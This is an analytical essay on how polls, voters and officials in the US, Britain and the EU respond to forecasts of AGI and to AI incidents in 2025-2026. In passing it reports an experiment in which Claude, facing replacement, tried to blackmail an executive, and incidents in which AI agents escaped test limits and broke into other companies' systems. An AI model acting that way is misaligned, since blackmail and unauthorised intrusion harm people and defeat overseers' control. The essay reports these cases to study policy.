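Most Americans wanted regulation long before the September warnings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71.0% of respondents to the AIMS supplement supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow it. The survey took place in 2023, when no chatbot could have done a week's programming. Two years later, nearly three-quarters of adults in a Future of Life Institute poll (2025) supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. By May 2026, nearly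 eight in ten voters said it was extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to the Fox News report *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast has probably risen less than it appears. It was 48.9% in the earlier AIMS survey and 64% in the later AP-NORC survey. But 18.6% of AIMS respondents said they were not sure, while almost no AP-NORC respondents were undecided. Among AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, 60% said "too fast". The share may therefore have risen by only a few points over three years of startling AI progress.

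The early polls can't prove that people want regulation regardless of when they expect AGI, because many people in 2023 already expected it very soon. AIMS would have found high support for regulation even if belief in near dates causes that support.

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and nearly three-quarters supported heavy regulation. Even if everyone in the 49% supported it, about a quarter of all adults did so without giving a near date, which is nearly half of those who hadn't given one. If some of the 49% didn't support it, support among the rest was higher. Belief in a near date is therefore clearly not necessary for support, though it might still make support more likely.

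In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of Americans called it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Therefore, at least two-thirds of the 27% who did not say they were concerned (at least 18% of all Americans) still considered guardrails important.

Message testing offers similar evidence. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off AI in a crisis. In an earlier round of research, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies were popular even though Engagious judged that the messages in that round, which cited warnings about catastrophe, had not made a plausible case for worrying.

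Most of these policies sound reasonable even for ordinary technology. People can want an off switch without having an opinion about superintelligence, so support is broad. But respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a safety test, and the question includes neither the test's price nor other uses of the government's time.

Belief in near dates might affect support for drastic measures more than support for regulation in general. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies prove advanced AI safe. A year later, after far more alarming news, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. This probably wasn't because opinion had turned against a pause, since Quinnipiac offered several options and 47% chose slowing down. Many people who would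 accept a pause if it were the only proposal evidently prefer a milder option when there is one. A voter who expected superintelligence next year would have less reason to settle for the milder option. Researchers are therefore more likely to find an effect of dates by asking people to choose among measures than by asking whether they favour regulation at all.

Support for the most popular proposals also has little room to grow. If 86% of people already want safety standards, a forecast that convinced everybody could add at most 14 points. But people could still come to care more about the issue.

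### How AI ranks against other issues

AI falls furthest behind on salience, the weight voters give an issue. In Jain's June poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. One-quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it in their top two.

Those two results also show that believing AI was likely to cause human extinction had little effect on voters' priorities. About 7% of voters who held that belief put AI in their top two issues (about 2% of all voters, out of 27%), compared with 5% to 6% of other voters (about 4% out of 73%). These shares are rough because they are calculated from rounded figures.

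There are several possible reasons. Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without really believing it, and others may think nothing can be done. The truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night, and brought up *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels that way has little reason to base a Senate vote on AI.

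Belief in near dates could change how high voters rank AI among political issues. A voter who expects extinction in 2080 can reasonably put the price of groceries first, but that is harder to justify if she expects it in 2030. A pollster could check whether, among people who are equally afraid of AI, those who give earlier dates rank it higher. If they do, belief in near dates would affect politics in a way that questions about support for regulation don't measure.

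Gallup's "most important problem" question, the usual measure of salience, is an even stricter test than Jain's because respondents name one problem instead of two. The AI Futures Project forecast that 4% would name AI in 2027, nearly seven times the roughly 0.6% who named computers or advancing technology at the end of 2025.

Voters appear much more concerned about AI when a question mentions only AI. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters say it is essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Most would probably say the same about plans for hospitals, roads or the national debt. The 81% doesn't measure how many voters will choose a candidate based on AI, nor does the 6% measure how many care about it.

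### AI in the 2026 midterms

Voters in the November 2026 midterm elections had strong opinions about AI but little confidence that either party would act on them. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, 39% trusted neither, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. President Trump had opposed slowing AI development, citing competition with China. 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, but the Democrats gained almost nothing from this.

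A simple model of voting explains why that matters. Suppose a voter compares two candidates by adding up

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

where $w_i$ is how much issue $i$ weighs with her and $d_i$ is how much better she thinks the first candidate is on it. She votes for the first candidate if $D$ is positive. A frightening forecast can raise the weight she gives to AI, but if she sees no difference between the candidates on AI, $d$ is zero and the issue contributes nothing. Nearly six in ten Americans saw no difference between the parties.

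By a rough calculation, if the 6% who put AI among their top two issues had the same party preferences as everyone else, the Democrats' two-point advantage on AI would have been worth about a tenth of a percentage point of the national vote. But that 6% may well have different preferences, and voters also judge individual candidates, so the effect could have been much larger in particular districts.

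AI's effect on what voters demanded was probably largest where data centers were at issue. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centers had taken a prominent role in major races. Voters can hold a council or a governor responsible for a data center, and candidates can differ visibly on whether to allow one. But opposition to data centers is a poor measure of belief in AI forecasts. A homeowner who thinks AI is mostly hype has even more reason to resent a huge building that she thinks will raise her electricity bill.

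Four days before the vote, the technology site Tech.co published "Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week" (Mousicos, 2026). Its evidence was a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Opposition alone doesn't make AI a voting issue, because a voter would also have to care about it more than about other issues and find a candidate who agreed with her.

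Politicians may have good reasons to avoid the subject. Battiston and colleagues found that AI was not prominent in party platforms or in parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, whereas the statements about AI in their study brought people's views closer together, with optimists responding more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists to the optimistic one. Parties may also not want to commit to a position while the effects of AI on individual voters are so uncertain.

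That could change once voters know which party stands for what. Battiston and colleagues used fictitious politicians, so readers had no party loyalty to guide them. Real politicians belong to parties whose supporters differ on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the survey behind *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, beliefs about who gains and loses from AI already followed party lines. But similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. This agreement makes a law easier to pass but gives neither party a reason to campaign on it.

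Job losses could also make AI a voting issue, even among people who don't believe the forecasts. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that if AI makes the economy boom while jobs disappear, voters will be furious at being shut out and may stop the boom. But their anger could come too late for measures that have to be in place before the AI arrives.

### When public opinion moves policy

Political scientists have found that governments often follow public opinion, but not reliably. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. When policy changed after opinion had, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. In some of these cases politicians may have persuaded the public, but the pattern is what one would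 expect if officials focus most on issues that could lose them votes.

Support for AI regulation is widespread and has lasted for years, but AI still ranks low among voters' priorities. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Politicians risk little by disappointing that majority as long as few of its members base their votes on the issue. If belief in near dates affects policy through voters, it is therefore more likely to do so by making AI a higher priority than by winning over opponents of regulation, since there are few of them.

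Even strong majorities often fail to get what they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page also found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for what wealthy people and organized interest groups wanted. Other political scientists have disputed the second finding, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate.

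## What officials believe and what they act on

A minister or a member of Congress who finds a forecast credible can hold a hearing, draft a bill or start a negotiation even if AI sways few voters. So if disbelief holds governments back, officials' disbelief may matter more than the public's.

### Whether officials expect AGI

Few members of Congress talk as though they expect AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, names 21 who do, or about 4% of Congress. The post used one AI model to search for every member's public statements about AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. It found no obvious split between the parties.

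The count measures what members say, which may differ from what they believe. The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, some of whom may never have had a reason to discuss AGI in public. The author called the scores noisy, though the ones they checked seemed reasonable. One reader who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

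The 21 members also disagree about what to do. According to the post, 11 are concerned about safety, three are somewhat or possibly concerned, and seven care only or mainly about losing a race with China. These seven, a third of the members who take AGI seriously, have a reason to want faster development, so convincing the rest of Congress that AGI is near would not necessarily lead to more regulation.

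National security specialists are much more open about expecting AGI, at least when they can answer anonymously. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank; 87% were serving or had served in the US government. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. (Experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050 for a similarly demanding kind of AGI.) The survey's median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought AGI would never lead to it.

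The survey covered officials who specialize in AI, not officials in general. IST invited 350 people whom it found through professional contacts and those contacts' suggestions, and 93% of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. In written comments, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

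The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Publicity from the Institute for Security and Technology made this sound like firmer agreement. Its press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presented the 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to be operating outside human control. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would be.

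The phrase about safety taking a back seat comes from one respondent, who expected this to continue while politicians pressed for deregulation. When IST asked everyone how to balance speed and safety, 38% wanted to weigh them evenly, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. But many respondents think the country is taking too large a risk. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who answered both questions, 45% thought the risk was higher than society should accept, and another 16% gave the same range for both.

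Local officials' views changed quickly once they saw what AI could do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and about 500 again a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
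| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but a chatbot that anyone could try is a more likely explanation for the jump in support for regulation than a forecast. They expect further sudden advances to cause similar jumps. Despite this support, only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not.

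There is less evidence about legislators elsewhere. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% thought they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. MPs have heard much more about AGI since then. In January 2026, for example, a parliamentary group on AI took evidence from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and other experts, according to the law firm CMS.

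### What prompted action in Washington

Most official steps in Washington followed something AI had already done. The main exception is a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told lawmakers there that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

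Clark also described an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude discover that a fictional company was about to replace it. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the law. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson as suspecting that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

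The forecast alarmed the committee but did not settle which policies it should adopt. Clark wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of AI models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished the commercial race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, warned that the United States could lose by giving in to its fears and slowing down. The committee's leaders already had bills to track advanced chips and to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, and members could support both without believing Clark's predicted date.

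Congress has taken at least one step that rests on forecasts. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include studying how AI might develop towards AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see the committee as part of a wider push to adopt AI faster. They quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

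Nine days after Anthropic announced its Mythos preview in April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Min, 2026) describes members of both parties expressing worry. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no confidence that Congress would set sensible limits. *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (GovExec, 2026) reports that members of the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on Mythos the next month.

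Thirty-five House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on May 13 (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). Their letter relied on Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, more than 99% of which still had no fix. They asked for a plan to handle the surge in reported flaws, access to such models for trusted defenders, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in AI's abilities, including its ability to do AI research. They wrote that agencies must be able to respond "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance".

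That wording allowed people who disagreed about timelines to sign the same letter. The January count used public statements to identify members who take AGI seriously. Those in the House were more likely than their colleagues to sign (five of 14, compared with about 7%), although committee assignments may explain some of the difference. But 30 of the 35 signatories were not in that group. A demonstrated ability persuaded many more legislators to ask for something than talk of AGI had.

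The White House responded quickly but inconsistently. By the time the 35 members wrote, its officials were already disagreeing about how aggressive new rules should be (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). On May 21, Trump said he was calling off a widely anticipated order to rein in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, he signed an order on AI innovation and security that gave tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, among others. In a letter later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the government's AI testing center had been told to stop publishing its findings. Lawfare questioned whether Cairncross's office was leading the response to Mythos.

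Early in 2026, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Within a few months, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House had proposed laws to limit military AI. The January count classes Slotkin as mainly worried about losing to China, which shows how rough such labels are. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule that would keep AI out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Legislators could support this without a view on when AGI would arrive.

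In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI had hacked other companies' systems. Two House members asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Sanders, bases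 the case for the bill on the recent incidents and on company leaders' admissions that they do not fully understand or control their technology. It gives no date for superintelligence. Coxon's resignation came five days after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted the bill.

Sanders and Casar may not have needed a predicted arrival date for superintelligence to write *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Act defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to AGI than to what most forecasters mean by superintelligence, and a lawyer could argue that some current models already qualify.

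On September 13, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

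This is the clearest case of a powerful official refusing to act partly because he does not believe the warnings. But even if Trump came to think the danger was real, he could still refuse to slow down for fear that China would not, so his answer doesn't show that greater belief would have changed the decision.

**Talks with China.** After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

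Neither government has tied these talks to a forecast date. The July incidents, the warnings from AI company staff, the polls that followed and a wish to have something to announce may all have contributed. The choice of superintelligence as a topic suggests that forecasts had some influence, since nobody has built it yet. The talks also show that a president can dismiss a warning in public and still think it worth discussing with another government.

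### Britain and the European Commission

British ministers acknowledge forecasts of AGI without committing to new laws. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January written answer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the minister Kanishka Narayan called AGI uncertain but said the possibility "must be taken seriously".

An exchange in the House of Lords on February 3 shows how little forecast dates affected the government's position. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong said on the government's behalf that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence would emerge within "the next couple of years", though he had not said that. Lord Ranger then said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Leong corrected neither of them.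 When Berger asked when the government would regulate, he promised to legislate "where necessary".

However, Britain has spent money on the possibility. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and deceiving people. Leong said it had run more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months. This spending suggests that the government doesn't consider advanced AI a fantasy, though it might be expected to do more if it took forecasts for 2030 seriously.

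Backbench legislators have gone further. According to Hansard, a member cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI that might escape human control during a Lords debate in January. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs, to a government bill. The amendment would require a minister to report on superintelligence as a threat to national security.

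The July incidents led to more ordinary scrutiny. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update in a letter dated September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which began with the escape of OpenAI's agents. As in Washington, an event prompted legislators' questions.

In May 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this "already next year". Dozens of scientists later asked her to retract the claim. The Commission had supported it with statements from the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman, which the scientists dismissed as marketing.

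The scientists had a good point about the evidence, but her forecast looks better after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 than their criticism suggested it would. Still, no one can settle whether she was right, because "human reasoning" is too vague.

Von der Leyen's forecast seems to have had little effect on what the Commission did. She used it to illustrate how fast the world was changing and why the EU's next long-term budget should be more flexible. A more flexible budget would be sensible whether or not she was right about AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Someone who expected human-level reasoning within months might have wanted those rules sooner, though companies had complained that the standards they needed were not ready.

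### Why an official who believes a forecast may not act

A simple calculation shows why belief may not be enough. An official who judged a safety law only on its merits would support it if

$$p \, e \, L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that dangerous AI arrives, $L$ is the harm it would do, $e$ is the share of that harm the law would prevent, and $C$ is the law's cost. Finding a forecast credible raises only $p$. Suppose a skeptical senator puts the danger at 10% and thinks the law would prevent half the harm, so she expects it to save 5% of $L$. Her colleague puts the danger at 40% but thinks China would build the same AI anyway, so that an American law would prevent only a tenth of the harm. He expects it to save 4% of $L$. The skeptic has slightly more reason to vote for the law than the believer.

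The sooner an official expects superintelligence, and the more powerful they expect it to be, the worse it seems to let China build it first. This would explain why some members of Congress who take AGI seriously talk mainly about racing China.

Critics reply that China might slow down too. In a podcast interview, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China will win if America slows down "complete BS" (Lindsay, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*). There is some evidence that Beijing will hold back its own companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China makes developers register their models and test them with thousands of sensitive questions. The models must answer at least 90% of these "correctly". At first, some companies waited several months to learn whether they could release a model.

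Those tests are largely about political control, so they don't prove that China would accept delays for safety. But AI that nobody can control would threaten the Communist Party too. Many American specialists also seem open to an agreement. In IST's survey, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, with only 10% opposed.

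Officials often depend on AI companies to tell them what AI can do. Several of IST's respondents complained that the government has too few technical experts and no independent way to evaluate models, which makes it easier for companies to shape policy for profit. Companies also lobby directly. Transformer reports that in June 2025, while lawmakers were considering Clark's forecast, a group funded by Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

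But the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 a few days later, so lobbying does not always succeed. Industry pressure also can't easily explain Trump's refusal in September 2026, because by then Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all publicly supported a slowdown. Other companies may have opposed one, however, and Trump could have listened to the executives who agreed with him.

Members of Congress do not agree on a remedy. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, which could send developers to prison, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in response to the same danger. Their bill, which Common Dreams contrasts with the ban, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

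Officials seeking advice may find that specialists agree on the need to act but disagree about what to do. Among the 42 people who answered IST's questions on cybersecurity, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard, but no approach had majority support: 36% preferred federal rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% preferred sector rules alone, and 26% preferred federal requirements across all sectors.

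Politicians may gain more from responding to a disaster than from preventing one, because voters can see relief payments more easily than damage that was avoided. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results with government spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage.

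AI safety has the same problem. If a safety test stops a catastrophe, most people will never know, but they may notice that a new model came out six months late. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) therefore considers significant safety laws unlikely before a major incident. The comparison has limits, because natural disasters recur and a government can usually rebuild afterwards, whereas there may be no recovery for voters to reward if the worst AI forecasts are right.

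Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor found that American officials had plenty of evidence of the coming attack, but it was mixed with many irrelevant and misleading signals. *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines experts whose correct predictions people ignored, including before Hurricane Katrina. It found that officials tend to discount events that have never happened before, may be unable to judge technical evidence, and may each assume the problem belongs to someone else. All three apply to AI. Lawfare, for example, expressed doubts about who was leading the response to Mythos, and such unclear responsibility would be a problem even if everyone involved believed the warnings.

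Studies of ignored warnings can be misleading because they usually cover warnings that came true. An official in 1941 or 2005 also received many warnings about disasters that never happened, and could not have acted on all of them. Such studies help explain how a good warning fails, but they can't show how often officials should have listened.

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email thousands of US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails included a story about a person affected by AI, some included expert information, and others gave only background on the think tank. Legislators were more likely to engage with emails that included a story or expert information, and the two worked about equally well, so a scenario like *AI 2027* could get as much attention in politics as METR's measurements. But the experiment measured interest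 in an email, and a legislator can click on a link without believing what she reads or changing her vote.

### Whether officials believe forecasts too easily

Some critics think officials already rely too much on uncertain forecasts, and export controls are their best example. In December 2025, Trump decided to approve licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China, and former Biden administration officials objected. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argues that their objections depend on superintelligence being near. If it isn't, strict controls may achieve little while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

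The critics can also point out that an American AI company that persuades Congress AGI is two years away may get protection from Chinese rivals and more government contracts. Some of IST's respondents similarly complained that companies define AGI to suit themselves and use it to attract investment. One thought that neither AGI nor superintelligence was a useful idea for making policy.

Part of this argument is now out of date. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the Mythos preview in April showed that AI progress had not plateaued, contrary to what the Brookings commentary claimed that February. Some reasons to restrict chip sales also don't depend on superintelligence. At the 2025 hearing, for instance, members worried about China's use of AI for surveillance and weapons.

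The broader objection is still strong against expensive measures that are useful only if a forecast is right, but it is much weaker against cheap ones. An official who sees a 5% chance of dangerous AI, and thinks a testing program would prevent a tenth of the harm, should still support the program if it costs less than 0.5% of that harm. Fixing the flaws that Mythos found is worthwhile even if AI never improves again.

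Critics who think officials believe forecasts of rapid progress too readily should also examine decisions to speed up AI adoption. In its strategy, the Pentagon accepts the risks of imperfect alignment because it assumes that moving too slowly would be worse. That assumption is reasonable if AI will soon decide who wins wars, but much less so if such AI is decades away, because the military could then wait for more reliable systems. Several IST respondents considered mid-2026 models too error-prone to use without close human checking.
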